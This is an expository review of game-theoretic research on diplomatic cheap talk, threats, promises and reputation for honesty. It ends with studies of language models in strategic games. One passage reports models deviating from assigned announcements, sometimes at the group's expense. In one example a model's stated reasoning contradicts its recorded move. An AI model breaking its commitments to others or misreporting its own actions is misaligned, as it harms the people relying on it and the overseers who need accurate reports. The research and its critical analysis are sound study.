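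Now suppose that there are two kinds of challenger and the defender cannot tell which it faces. One in four challengers is hesitant and, like the original challenger, would suffer losses of 20 in a war with a strong defender. The rest are determined and would suffer losses of only 10, so they expect to gain 0.5 × 30 − 10 = 5 from such a war. A determined challenger can also spend 2 on preparing a surprise attack, which raises its chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent and its expected gain to 0.6 × 30 − 10 − 2 = 6.

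If challengers believe the threat "I will fight", a hesitant one backs off. A determined one attacks by surprise because that gives it 6 rather than 5. The defender then cannot give way and has a 40 percent chance of winning. A strong defender expects 0.4 × 30 − 10 = 2 from this war, and a weak one expects 0.4 × 30 − 25 = −13.

| | Says nothing | Threatens a hesitant challenger (1 in 4) | Threatens a determined challenger (3 in 4) | Average from threatening |
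|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong defender | 5 | 30 | 2 | 9 |
| Weak defender | 0 | 30 | −13 | −2.25 |

Threatening helps strong defenders and hurts weak ones, so only strong defenders threaten and challengers are right to believe them. The threat is still cheap talk because it can hurt the defender only through the challenger's reaction. If half of all defenders are strong, war breaks out 37.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent when nobody can talk.

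The result holds only when determined challengers make up between about 70 and 89 percent of all challengers. Below that range, weak defenders gain from threatening too, so the threat stops being informative. Above it, even a strong defender does better to say nothing.

### Trager's model of threats

Trager's model has the same structure. The sender first chooses whether to make a threat. The receiver then decides whether to take the step the sender objects to, and whether to prepare for war, which can mean building arms, mobilising troops, finding allies or getting ready to strike first. Finally, each side may attack. Each side knows its own costs of war but not the other's.

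Trager proves that if preparation makes no difference to a war, a threat cannot change what the receiver does, at least when neither side acts at random. If preparation does help, some threats can be informative, provided that neither side is too sure of the other's resolve. This holds if the burden of preparing is at least as large for the receiver as the benefit of taking the disputed step. If the burden were much smaller, the receiver might take the step and prepare at the same time, to deter the sender from responding, and a threat might then gain the sender nothing.

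In Trager's numerical example, the receiver at first puts the chance that the sender would fight over the step at 14 percent. About 46 percent of senders make a threat. After a threat the receiver's estimate rises to 31 percent, and after silence it falls to zero. The receiver backs down 66 percent of the time when threatened and never otherwise. (The range of war costs that the article gives for the sender, 0.15 to 0.75, does not produce these percentages, but a range of 0.015 to 0.615 does.)

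More than two thirds of these threats are therefore bluffs, but they work. The bluffing senders would not fight over the step, but they care enough about it to accept a 34 percent risk that the receiver will prepare and attack. Senders with higher war costs will not accept that risk, so they make no threat.

Trager reports that this kind of talk made war less likely in his simulations, but the percentages in his example suggest otherwise. If 46 percent of senders make a threat and 34 percent of receivers respond by attacking, war breaks out about 16 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent without talk. An informative threat can therefore provoke a war that would not have happened if the sender had stayed silent.

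Threats are most informative when the receiver seems likely to resist, because a sender risks little by threatening a rival that will probably yield. In a variant of the example where receivers are more likely to be resolved, a threat raises the estimate from 14 to 49 percent. In a variant where they are less likely to be resolved, it raises the estimate only to 26 percent.

The model assumes that the disputed step has a fixed size. Trager concedes that if a receiver that had prepared for war could simply take more, it would have no need to attack. In the model as it stands, the receiver would then learn nothing from threats. He considers the assumption reasonable in only some disputes.

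He also argues that the receiver's reaction can deter bluffing even without war, since a hostile alliance or an arms build-up would weaken the sender in later disputes. But a hostile alliance may harm a bluffing sender as much as a sincere one. When it does, the risk of provoking one can distinguish the two only if the sincere sender gains more from being believed, for instance because it values the issue more. That condition is plausible for 1876, when Russia did not know how much Germany valued Austria's survival.

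States often respond to threats with more than a refusal. When Austria threatened Russia during the Crimean War, Russia later helped France and Sardinia take northern Italy from Austria. After President Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev threatened each other over Berlin in June 1961, Khrushchev approved most of a KGB plan to tie down American resources around the world. Kennedy told his military chiefs that the United States might want to be the one to escalate from a local war to a nuclear one.

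### Why resolved states sometimes give no warning

The receiver's reaction can also keep a sender from making a sincere threat. Suppose 95 percent of challengers in the valley are determined. A strong defender that threatens them expects a payoff of 0.05 × 30 + 0.95 × 2 = 3.4, which is less than the 5 it gets by keeping quiet and fighting a challenger that has not prepared. It therefore keeps quiet and ends up fighting even the few hesitant challengers who would have backed off if warned.

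Trager calls such conflicts "diplomatically avoidable wars". In these wars, a resolved state could believably warn its rival that it will fight, which it cannot do in Fearon's model, but it chooses not to because the rival would probably use the warning to prepare. Trager's example is Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor. If Israel had first demanded that Iraq stop building the reactor, Iraq would most likely have mobilised its air defences instead of complying.

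Silence can be poor evidence of peaceful intentions, because in part of the model's range the most resolved senders attack without warning. Somewhat less resolved senders make threats and carry them out, those with still less resolve bluff, and the least resolved neither threaten nor fight. In the variant where a threat raises the receiver's estimate from 14 to 49 percent, silence lowers it only to 13 percent.

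### What a large demand gives up

A sender can also show resolve by how much it asks for. In 1859, Piedmont was inspiring revolts in Austria's Italian provinces, and Austria demanded that it demobilise its army. A proposed compromise would have required Austria to pull its own troops back from the border in return. Austria privately refused, and the British ambassador in Vienna, Lord Loftus, concluded he had "not the smallest hope" of its agreeing to any such arrangement.

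Trager (2013), in *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve*, suggests that Loftus inferred from Austria's insistence on its full demand that the part the compromise left out mattered to Austria. Piedmont was much more likely to accept the compromise than the full demand, so Austria was giving up a good chance of getting part of what it wanted without a war.

The model behind this argument has three possible settlements. Suppose they give the sender a quarter, a half or three quarters of a province. The sender says which one it insists on, the receiver picks one of the three, and the sender then accepts it or goes to war. To avoid a war, one receiver in five would concede three quarters, two in five would concede at most half, and two in five would concede only a quarter.

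A sender that would never fight expects 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.40 of the province if it asks for half, because three receivers in five agree and the others leave it with a quarter. If it asks for three quarters, only one receiver in five agrees, and it expects 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.35. A moderately resolved sender, which would rather fight than accept a quarter, also does better with the smaller demand. If it values war as much as 0.35 of the province, it expects 0.44 from asking for half and 0.43 from three quarters. Only a sender that would fight rather than accept half makes the larger demand, so the receiver can be certain that the demand is serious.

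The large demand stops being informative if the receiver is too likely to grant it. If two receivers in five would concede three quarters, a sender that would never fight could expect 0.45 from demanding that much, so it would bluff.

A sender that lacks resolve risks losing the compromise when it makes these demands. Unlike the threats in the valley, the demands do not expose such a sender to a war it does not want, because only the sender can start one.

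A sender that offers a compromise, such as asking for half of what is in dispute, reveals that it is not the most resolved type and might accept even less. In 1870, after Prussia had captured Napoleon III, France privately indicated a range of concessions it would make for peace. The British ambassador concluded that France would give up almost anything except its territory. A sender may accept looking weaker because a smaller demand is more likely to succeed.

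In February 1991, Iraq offered to leave Kuwait City in four days and the rest of Kuwait in 21. The United States insisted on two days and seven days, which would have forced Iraq to abandon much of its equipment. The Iraqis had strong reason to believe that any American government that cared only about Kuwait would accept their timetable. By insisting on the faster one, the United States indicated that it would also fight to weaken the Iraqi army.

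### Why a single take-it-or-leave-it offer defeats the signal

In Fearon's example, two sides are dividing $100. Side B announces what a war would cost it, and side A then makes one demand, which B must accept or fight over. Suppose B truthfully says that war would cost it $20. If each side is equally likely to win, B expects to net $30 from war, so A demands $70 and leaves B $30. B gains nothing by telling the truth, so it might as well claim that war would cost it nothing. A would leave it $50 if it believed that claim.

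A large demand is informative only if a smaller one would have brought the sender something better than war. In Fearon's model it may not, and Trager traces this to two features of the model. One side makes the only offer, and it can divide the prize as finely as it likes, so it can offer the other side a settlement that is no better than war. If only a few settlements are practical, or if both sides must cooperate to carry one out, they usually share the gains from peace. Trager points to the relief in Washington when the Cuban missile crisis ended. American leaders had been willing to attack, but they clearly preferred the settlement.

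The second requirement is that a larger demand must be more likely to fail even when the receiver believes it. Trager's main model meets this requirement by assuming that, for the most resolved types, no settlement exists that both sides prefer to war. This is a strong assumption, because when war is costly and the prize can be divided, there is normally some deal that both sides prefer to fighting. He defends it with the 1938 crisis over Czechoslovakia, when neither Britain nor Germany knew whether the other would accept a settlement that gave Germany only the Sudetenland. He also shows that the result can hold when a deal is always possible, as long as a resolved sender demands more than some receivers will grant.

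### Several issues, third parties and secrecy

When two issues are in dispute, a sender can make itself more believable on one by giving way on the other. Kennedy wanted to convince Khrushchev about Berlin at their 1961 meeting, so he told him, "We are not now talking about Laos." In *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy*, Trager considers a case where the receiver initially sees a 60 percent chance that the sender would fight over the first issue. If the sender says that only this issue matters, the receiver becomes certain that the sender would fight over it, and concedes.

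A sender that cares about only one issue could claim to care about both. The receiver would then concede both issues 64 percent of the time and neither the other 36 percent, in which case the sender would go to war. In the example, complete success is worth 50 and war 20, so exaggerating yields an average of 39.2. The sender tells the truth because doing so yields a certain 45.

Trager (2015) argues in *Diplomatic Signaling among Multiple States* that a third party's promise to support a smaller state may embolden that state to make demands that lead to war. The third party must then join the war or watch the smaller state fight alone. A third party that is unwilling to fight has reason not to promise support, provided that its interests are close enough to the smaller state's. Even a private promise can therefore inform the adversary, which may infer it from the smaller state's behaviour.

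The backer must be strong enough for its support to matter, but not so strong that the adversary would always yield. If the adversary always yielded, a promise would carry no risk, and backers unwilling to keep it would make it too. In Trager's example, firm US support for full independence might lead Taiwan to take steps that provoke a Chinese attack, so China would be right to take such a commitment seriously.

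Secrecy can make a threat effective without making it more believable. Kurizaki (2007), in *Efficient Secrecy*, studies crises in which both governments have a domestic audience. In his model, a private threat of limited credibility can be as effective as a fully credible public one, because the leaders who receive it can back down without being punished at home. He illustrates this with the Alaska boundary dispute.

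The original challenger in the valley backs off if it sees at least a 60 percent chance of a fight. If the defender makes the threat publicly and the challenger's own public would impose a loss of 10 for yielding, the challenger backs off only when that chance is at least 80 percent. A private threat can therefore succeed with less evidence of the defender's resolve.

### Why claims of strength are harder to believe than claims of resolve

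So far, the sender's secret has been its resolve, and if the receiver believes the sender's claim, it prepares for war in general. When the secret is a capability, the receiver can prepare against that specific capability. Slantchev builds his model of feigned weakness around this problem.

In the model, a state that knows whether it is strong or weak makes a demand. If its opponent refuses, war follows, but the opponent first decides whether to pay for additional forces. Slantchev assumes that the additional forces are worth their price only against a strong state. Suppose, to put invented figures on it, that they would cut a strong state's chance of winning from 80 to 50 percent and a weak state's from 40 to 35 percent, and that they cost the opponent a tenth of the prize. The opponent then pays for them if it sees more than a 20 percent chance that it faces a strong state:

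(0.10 − 0.05) / (0.30 − 0.05) = 0.20.

A strong state wants to look strong while bargaining but weak if war is coming. It has to choose its demand before it knows whether there will be a war, so it sometimes feigns weakness by making a modest demand.

In 1950, China hid its troops and softened its terms, at one point indicating that South Korean forces could cross into North Korea as long as the Americans did not. American officials took the lack of visible preparation as a sign that China would not intervene. In Slantchev's model, this inference is unsafe because a strong state may have the best reason to send no signal. He suggests that democracies may be at a disadvantage in such crises because they find it hard to hide their resolve.

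Not every state wants to look strong. Some weak states do not want to look resolved because they could not withstand the reaction, which makes threats more believable. But modest statements become less believable, because some strong states want to hide their strength to keep the advantage of surprise.

Being worse off if believed does not make a state's boasts about its strength much more believable. With the figures above, an opponent that believes such a boast cuts an honest state's chance of winning by 30 percentage points and a liar's by only five. A state that lies about having a secret weapon, for example, loses little when its rival prepares a defence against it. Being believed therefore hurts honest states more than liars, when it would need to hurt liars more to make the boast believable.

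The threats in the valley have a similar limit. The weak defender there had a good army but dreaded losses. Another defender might lose only 10 in a war but have just one chance in five of winning, or one in ten after a surprise attack. It would expect 0.1 × 30 − 10 = −7 from a war that began with a surprise attack. Threatening would bring it 0.25 × 30 − 0.75 × 7 = 2.25 on average, while silence would bring it nothing, so it would bluff. The threat therefore filters out defenders that fear war, but not all of those that would fight badly.

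### What British officials recorded

Trager tested his ideas on the Confidential Print, a collection of documents that the British Foreign Office circulated to the cabinet, its own officials and the monarch. Maddux, Hall and colleagues (2020) review the resulting book, *Diplomacy*, in *Roundtable XI-16*, and Trager replies to them.

Trager built two datasets. The first records the inferences British officials drew between 1855 and July 1914 about the security-related behaviour and intentions of Europe's other great powers. The second records every security-related demand, offer and assurance by those powers that appears in the documents from 1900 to the outbreak of war in 1914. Most statistical studies of threats look only at whether the other side backed down, but Trager's data also include the conclusions officials wrote down and their reasons for them.

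About half of the inferences came from diplomacy, far more than from military factors such as weapons programmes or calculations of relative power. The officials' beliefs generally changed as Trager's models predict. For example, threats from weaker adversaries conveyed more information, as they should if a weaker state risks more by making them.

Anne Sartori, one of the reviewers, doubts that such documents show exactly what their writers thought. Officials write to win arguments and to make themselves or their embassy look good, and they may not know why they reached a conclusion. Those who work for a foreign ministry are also likely to write more about what they learned from diplomacy than about military matters. This last point weakens the comparison between diplomatic and military sources more than it weakens the finding about weaker adversaries, which compares threats with one another.

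Todd Hall adds that the documents cannot show which signals officials overlooked, or how shared prejudices shaped their interpretation of the signals they noticed. He also asks whether the results would hold outside the small circle of European diplomats, who knew the same rules and expected the same moves. Trager largely accepts these points, agreeing that the reasons officials gave may be rationalisations and that what they left out may matter as much as what they wrote.

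Marcus Holmes questions whether a state's resolve reveals what it intends to do. Austria's refusal in 1859 showed that it would not back down, but it might have kept negotiating or looked for allies instead of fighting. He also asks whether both sides always agree on what counts as a large demand. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, suffered heavily for his visit to Israel in 1977, yet the Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin, was still not convinced that he wanted peace. Trager answers that all deliberate communication depends on some prior shared understanding.

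Brian Rathbun objects to the models themselves because he sees no rational reason for a state to walk away from talks when its rival asks for too much, or to damage a profitable relationship over a threat. In his view, threats and large demands are informative because everyone knows people are spiteful.

Trager replies that a calm government could react in the same way. If a rival will go to war unless a state gives up its nuclear weapons programme, offering some conventional weapons instead would weaken the state without preventing the war. The state would do better to look for a protector or even to strike first. He concedes that the models depend on what each side expects of the other, and that rationality alone does not always determine those expectations. In some situations, every concession will be a sign of weakness if leaders treat it that way.

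## Announcing what one will do: when a stated intention is believable

In the valley, the challenger treats the defender's statement about the future, "I will fight," as evidence of what kind of defender it faces, because saying it does not change whether the defender would fight. Other statements concern a choice that is still open. Suppose two states have armies on a common border and neither has decided whether to strike. If one says "I will hold back if you do" and the other believes it, both may act differently than they would have if neither had spoken.

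Farrell and Rabin propose two tests for stated intentions. A statement is *self-committing* if the sender would want to carry it out once the receiver believed it. It is *self-signalling* if the sender wants the receiver to believe it only when it is true. Only the second test applies to a claim about a fixed fact, such as the size of an army, because the receiver's belief does not change the fact.

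Both tests are easy to pass when two people want the same thing. In one of Farrell and Rabin's examples, Susan and Roberto want to eat together, their town has three equally good restaurants, and Susan says she is going to the second. Roberto can believe her for two reasons. If he does, he will go there, so she will want to go there too. And if she were going somewhere else, she would not want him to believe her, because she would end up eating alone.

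### The same promise in two games

Now each of the two states chooses between holding back and attacking without seeing the other's choice. So "I will hold back if you do" amounts to "I am going to hold back, and I expect you to do the same." Farrell and Rabin's payoffs for a joint project and for a hunt apply equally well to armies. In each cell, the first number is state A's payoff and the second is state B's.

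The first game is a *prisoner's dilemma*:

| | B holds back | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 7, 7 | 5, 8 |
| A attacks | 8, 5 | 6, 6 |

Attacking brings A one point more than holding back, whatever B does. A's promise to hold back is not self-committing, because if B believed it and held back, A would attack and get 8 instead of 7. It is not self-signalling either, because A wants B to hold back even when A plans to attack, which gives A 8 instead of 6. B would attack even if it believed the promise, so both states end up with 6, although both would prefer the 7 each would get if both held back.

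The second game is a *stag hunt*, named after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch rabbits alone:

| | B holds back | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| A attacks | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Here a state gets 8 if it attacks a rival that holds back, but 9 if it holds back too. It attacks only because it fears that the other will, since holding back would then leave it with nothing. A's promise to hold back is now self-committing, because if A thinks B believes it, A expects B to hold back and wants to do the same.

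Mutual restraint and mutual attack are both equilibria of this game. Restraint is better for both states but riskier. If A puts the chance that B will hold back at *p*, it expects 9*p* from holding back and 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*), or 7 + *p*, from attacking. A holds back only if *p* is above 7/8, so B's promise of restraint has to make A more than 87.5 percent sure that B will keep it.

### Aumann's objection

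In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann argued that the promise is worthless even in the stag hunt. A state that plans to attack still wants its rival to hold back, because it then gets 8 instead of 7, so it will make the same promise as a state that means it. The promise is self-committing but not self-signalling. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, quotes Aumann's conclusion that an agreement on the better outcome "conveys no information about what the players will do". Because of this argument, the game theorist John Harsanyi stopped giving any weight to which equilibrium is better for both players and predicted the less risky one.

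But in the stag hunt a state plans to attack only if it expects its rival to attack, so it does not expect its promise to work. Joseph Farrell made a similar reply in 1988, before Aumann's argument appeared in print. He found the objection compelling if the sender chooses its move before its message. A state that has already ordered an attack has every reason to lie. If the sender speaks first and decides afterwards, the matter is less clear, because a state that expects to be believed does best to keep its promise, which brings it 9 instead of 8.

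Charness points out that believing such promises and disbelieving them are both consistent. If nobody believes them, the sender will attack out of fear, which justifies the disbelief, whereas if everybody believes them, the sender will hold back, which justifies the belief.

Farrell and Rabin accept the force of the objection but suspect that talk would still help a good deal to bring about restraint. They compare the stag hunt to two firms that compete repeatedly, one of which says, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." If each firm will return to full competition once the other cheats, the proposal can be self-committing. It is not self-signalling, because a firm that means to cheat also profits when its rival cuts output. Antitrust law nonetheless discourages such conversations, and Farrell and Rabin think that experiments generally support the law. They add that the proposal would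 become self-signalling if the punishment left a cheating firm sufficiently worse off than if it had never cooperated.

Aumann's objection also depends on how much an attacker gains from the other side's restraint. If attacking gave a state a payoff of 7 whether or not its rival was ready, a state planning to attack would gain nothing by promising to hold back. Promises of restraint should therefore be easier to believe across a heavily fortified border, where surprise gives an attacker little advantage, than where the first strike decides the war.

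### When people keep such promises

Charness tested the objection with students in Barcelona. In each round, one student in each pair marked a slip of paper to show which of two moves they intended to make, and then both students chose their moves. They played ten rounds, with anonymous partners redrawn each round. Charness used three versions of the stag hunt, one with the payoffs above multiplied by ten, and a prisoner's dilemma for comparison.

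| | Senders who promised to cooperate | Promises kept | Rounds in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, no messages | – | – | 16% |
| Stag hunt, message before decision | 95% | 94% | 86% |
| Stag hunt, decision before message | 82% | 57% | 38% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, message before decision | 79% | 10% | 2% |

In the stag hunt, senders nearly always kept promises they made before the decision, and receivers were right to rely on them. In the prisoner's dilemma, senders broke 64 of their 71 promises, and few receivers had trusted them. Honesty or reluctance to break a written promise therefore cannot alone explain why the students kept their word in the stag hunt.

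The results also supported Farrell's point about timing. When senders had to record their decision before writing the message, two of six groups of students cooperated almost all the time, two soon almost stopped cooperating, and two were still divided at the end. These results did not differ significantly from those without messages in Charness's most conservative statistical test. Strict theory gives no obvious reason for the order to matter, since the receiver cannot see the decision either way. Charness suggests that deciding first makes the temptation to mislead more obvious to both players. In a crisis, a promise of restraint would therefore deserve more trust while a government is still deliberating than after it has decided, though its rival may not know which stage it has reached.

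Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When are Nash equilibria self-enforcing?*, found less trust in experiments where both players announced their intentions at the same time. In the first game, players announced cooperation 81 percent of the time but cooperated only 42 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent when they could not talk. Even when both had announced cooperation, only half of their choices were cooperative. In a second game, a player who defected earned the same whatever the other did, so a player planning to defect had no reason to mislead. When both players announced cooperation in that game, 96 percent of their choices were cooperative.

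This is the pattern Aumann's argument predicts, although cooperating in the second game also requires slightly less confidence that the other player will cooperate, 80 percent instead of 87.5. When Charness repeated the first game with only one player sending written messages, both students cooperated in 84 percent of rounds. He could not say whether the difference came from the paper slips, the one-way messages or the students. This evidence suggests that promises in a stag hunt are fragile, as Aumann thought, but still informative.

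### When each side may face a rival that always arms

The two states in the tables know each other's payoffs, but real governments may worry that their rival is one of the few that would attack or arm whatever anyone else did. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, model this worry. Two states decide at the same time whether to acquire new weapons. Each almost certainly likes it best when neither arms, but will arm if it thinks the other will. There is a small chance that a state prefers to arm whatever the other does.

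A small chance that a rival is a state that always arms can make an arms race certain. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 1 state in 100 always arms. Another arms if it sees at least a 1 percent risk of facing an armed rival, another at 2 percent, and so on up to 99 percent. The state that always arms creates a 1 percent risk, so the most nervous of the others arms too. That raises the risk to 2 percent, which is enough for the next state to arm, and so on until all of them do. In a 2001 version of the paper, Baliga and Sjöström call this a multiplier effect.

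They then let the states talk before choosing. If states that always arm are rare enough, there is an equilibrium in which an arms race almost never happens. To achieve this, talk has to stop the fear from spreading among the states that would rather not arm. It can't just get the dangerous states to identify themselves, because a state bent on arming would presumably rather face an unarmed rival, so it would promise restraint too, like the attacker in Aumann's argument. But babbling is an equilibrium here too, and it leaves the arms race as certain as before.

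Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, are more pessimistic. In their model, even minor misperceptions can prevent states from cooperating, and in many situations talking beforehand does not help. Talk therefore seems able to calm two frightened states when their fear comes from a small chance that the rival is aggressive, but it may not when the fear comes from slight misperceptions on both sides.

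### Announcements assigned to language models

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, examined whether announcements restrain language models. They put nine models into six games, each played once by three to five players. In each scenario, they told the model what it and the other players had publicly announced, then asked what it would actually do. The researchers assigned these announcements instead of letting the models write them, and went through all the possible combinations so that every model had the same opportunities to deviate.

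On average, the models did something other than what they had "announced" in 56.6 percent of scenarios. The rate ranged from 29.4 percent for Qwen3-30B to 68.2 percent for Gemini 3 Flash.

Not all of these deviations were betrayals. In one game, three players each catch up to five fish, and if the total exceeds nine, the lake collapses and nobody gets anything. Suppose a model announces two fish and the other players announce four each. If everyone keeps their word, the total is ten and the lake collapses. If the model catches only one, it saves the lake and gains a fish, but the study counts this as a broken promise. Models took 72.9 percent of their chances to gain by deviating without harming the group, and 38.4 percent of their chances to gain by deviating at the group's expense.

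The overall deviation rate also needs a baseline. If a model's moves were unrelated to its announcements, they would differ half the time in the three games with two possible moves and five times in six in the three games with six, for an average of 67 percent. GPT-5-mini's rate was 66.7 percent, so its announcements apparently had no effect on its moves. Seven of the other eight models deviated less often, so their announcements had some effect, though for most of them not much.

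Researchers can therefore use assigned announcements to test whether a commitment assigned to a model affects what it does next, and to compare models fairly. They can't use them to judge whether a model is honest, because lying means choosing to say something false, and these models did not choose what to say. In another of the games, diners split a bill equally, and each gains by ordering the expensive dish. A model that always orders it breaks its word whenever researchers make it announce the cheap one, but it might have announced the expensive one if it had been allowed to choose.

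A model's deviation from assigned announcements does not show that it would probably deviate from its own, although Shi and colleagues argue that it does. Charness's students usually kept their promises in the stag hunt because they had chosen promises worth keeping. An assigned announcement may not be worth keeping, even in a similar game. In the study's "weakest link" game, each player chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and receives three times the lowest effort in the group minus twice its own. If everyone announces 5, the announcement is self-committing. But if a model is assigned to announce 5 and another player announces and chooses 2, the model would get −4 by keeping its word and 2 by dropping to 2, which would harm nobody.

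The prompts also instructed the models to maximise their payout and gave them no reason to value keeping promises. Keeping a promise that reduced their payout would have meant disobeying the instructions.

The researchers then had another model, GPT-5.1, read the explanations that accompanied the 20,428 deviations. Half of the explanations did not mention the announcement. Another 34 percent mentioned it, or noted the change in neutral terms, without calling it a broken promise. Only 16 percent explicitly mentioned breaking a commitment or contained strategic reasoning about announcements. GPT-5-mini left out the announcement in 83 percent of its explanations, compared with 19 percent for Qwen3-235B.

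Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the promise-breaking is unreflective pursuit of payoffs, not deliberate deception. The models' explanations are weak evidence for this because the prompt asked only for "brief reasoning", so an explanation may omit something the model took into account. The record may also contain errors. In one published example, Qwen3-30B's explanation gives reasons for keeping its promise to catch no fish, but its recorded catch is five.

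### Steadier play, with or without a meaningful message

Messages can change what language models do even if nobody has to believe them. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, had pairs of small models (7 to 9 billion parameters) play four games for ten rounds each. In half of the matches, each model sent one sentence to the other before every round. The researchers measured how often a model changed its move from one round to the next, which shows how steady its play was but not whether it did what it had announced.

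With messages, the average rate of switching fell from 63.8 to 18.9 percent, and two of the four models account for most of the drop. Without messages, Qwen 2.5 and Granite 3.3 switched more than 90 percent of the time, usually in strict alternation. Messages lowered their rates by 83 and 74 percentage points, but lowered those of Gemma 2 and Falcon 3 by only 14.5 and 8.3 points. Lorè and colleagues note that the alternation is consistent with a simple tendency not to repeat the last move, though they did not test this. If so, much of the improvement came from breaking a habit that had little to do with strategy.

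*Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (Lore and Heydari, 2026), an earlier study by two of the same researchers, also found steadier play in the prisoner's dilemma, even though its prompts told the models to treat each other's statements with caution.

Messages also made cooperation more common. The share of rounds in which both models cooperated rose from 42 to 72 percent in the prisoner's dilemma and from 56 to 83 percent in the stag hunt. The two tests would predict a smaller effect in a prisoner's dilemma played once, but repeated rounds can give players a reason to keep promises. Believable promises are a weaker explanation for the similar rise in a game called Harmony, from 58 to 83 percent. In that game, cooperating is best for each player whatever the other does, so neither player needs the other's promise.

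The researchers replayed recorded games and changed only the text that the model saw just before its move, to separate the effect of a message's content from the effect of seeing any text at all. The irrelevant texts were sentences such as "The sky is blue." They then calculated how likely each model was to switch. The table shows how many percentage points each text took off that likelihood, compared with no text, so negative numbers mean more switching.

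| Text shown before the move | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The partner's actual message | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Irrelevant text | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| Irrelevant text labelled as the partner's message | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |

The content of a message mattered for Qwen, but irrelevant text still had more than half the effect of a real message. For Falcon, irrelevant text worked at least as well as a real message. The latest message did almost nothing to steady Gemma or Granite, so Granite's large improvement in the full games probably came from its own messages or from effects that built up over earlier rounds. Nonsense that seemed to come from the partner made all four models less steady. Qwen was just as steady when the researchers presented its own message as the partner's, so the effect did not depend on the partner's actual words.

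In a further test, the researchers varied both the partner's last move and the tone of its message, and here the message's content affected every model. Compared with a friendly message, a self-interested one made Gemma 11.9 points more likely to switch if the partner had just cooperated, and 24.3 points less likely if the partner had just defected. Gemma therefore responded to what a message said, but the averages in the table hide this because the direction of the effect depended on the partner's last move.

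Messages do not always help larger models to cooperate. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, tested GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick in three languages. In the prisoner's dilemma, talking generally made Llama more cooperative in English and Arabic but less so in Vietnamese, and it made GPT-4o slightly less cooperative in all three. In a repeated game where both players want to make the same choice but each prefers a different one, GPT-4o coordinated better without messages. Farrell and Rabin describe one way this can happen. Each player's announcement of its own favourite passes both tests, but if the two players speak at once and name different choices, the announcements cancel out.

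## A reputation for honesty sustained across repeated crises

In Charness's experiment, a student who broke a promise met a new partner in the next round, and that partner did not know about the broken promise. Governments seldom get such a fresh start, because other governments remember how their past disputes ended. *The Might of the Pen* (Sartori 2002) bases a theory of diplomacy on that memory. A state caught bluffing has trouble being believed in its next few disputes. States therefore have a reason to threaten only when they mean it, which gives others a reason to listen.

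The threats in her theory are pure cheap talk. They need neither mobilisation nor angry voters at home to back them, and a challenger that believes one does not respond by arming. The defender stays honest because of how later challengers will treat it.

The theory concerns a *reputation for honesty*, the expectation, based on past conduct, that a party's statements will be true. Most research on international reputation is about a *reputation for resolve*, the expectation that a party will fight. A state that gives up a small island without protest may damage its reputation for resolve, but it has not lied.

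### How the model works

The game repeats with no fixed end. In each period, a challenger is randomly paired with a defender that holds something the challenger wants. Each side privately learns how much it values the issue, and this value is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The two sides' values are independent of each other and of how much the same states valued earlier issues.

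The defender then either threatens to fight or says nothing, and neither choice in itself leaves the defender worse off. The challenger decides whether to attack. If it does, the defender fights or gives way.

Whoever ends up with the issue gets its value, and the other side gets nothing. In a war, the challenger wins with probability *p*, and each side loses *T* whether it wins or not. A challenger that values the issue at *c* expects *pc* − *T* from war, and a defender that values it at *d* expects (1 − *p*)*d* − *T*. Both sides know *p* and *T*, and the only thing each side doesn't know is how much the other values the issue, so the model is about claims of resolve.

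A defender that threatens and then gives way when the challenger attacks has exposed its bluff. In Sartori's example equilibrium, challengers ignore that defender's statements for two periods and then listen to it again.

Sartori warns on MIT's *Research & Publications* page that the article's mathematics contains typos, and she refers technical readers to the appendix of her 2005 book, *Deterrence by Diplomacy*. The example is still correct, since the payoffs above reproduce its figures apart from rounding.

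### Who concedes, who bluffs and who fights

The example sets *T* at 0.1 and *p* at 0.5. Suppose first that nobody listens to the defender. It fights if 0.5*d* − 0.1 is above zero, that is, for anything worth more than 0.2 to it, and gives way on the rest. The challenger therefore sees an 80 percent chance of a fight.

If the challenger puts the chance of a fight at *f*, its expected payoff from attacking is (1 − *f*)*c* + *f*(0.5*c* − 0.1). This is positive when *c* is above 0.1*f* / (1 − 0.5*f*). When *f* is 0.8, that threshold is 0.133, so about 13 percent of challengers do not attack.

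A defender in good standing, by contrast, makes no threat and gives way if the issue is worth less than 0.11 to it. It bluffs if the value is between 0.11 and 0.15. Above 0.15, it makes a threat it intends to carry out.

Before the defender speaks, the challenger estimates a 0.85 chance that the defender would fight. Of every 100 defenders, 89 threaten and 85 of those would fight, so a threat raises the estimate to 0.85/0.89, or about 0.955. Silence lowers it to zero, and every challenger attacks a silent defender. According to Sartori, a threat deters 19 percent of challengers (the rounded thresholds used here give 18 percent).

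| | Defender in good standing | Defender recently caught bluffing |
|---|---|---|
| Fights for issues worth more than | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Chance of a fight, as the challenger sees it after a threat | 0.955 | 0.80 |
| Challengers that a threat leaves undeterred | 81% | 87% |

So a reputation for honesty deters only about six more challengers in every hundred, and perfect honesty would not add much to that. Even if no defender ever bluffed, a threat would stop only the 20 percent of challengers that value the issue at less than 0.2, because the others would gain from fighting even if they were certain of war.

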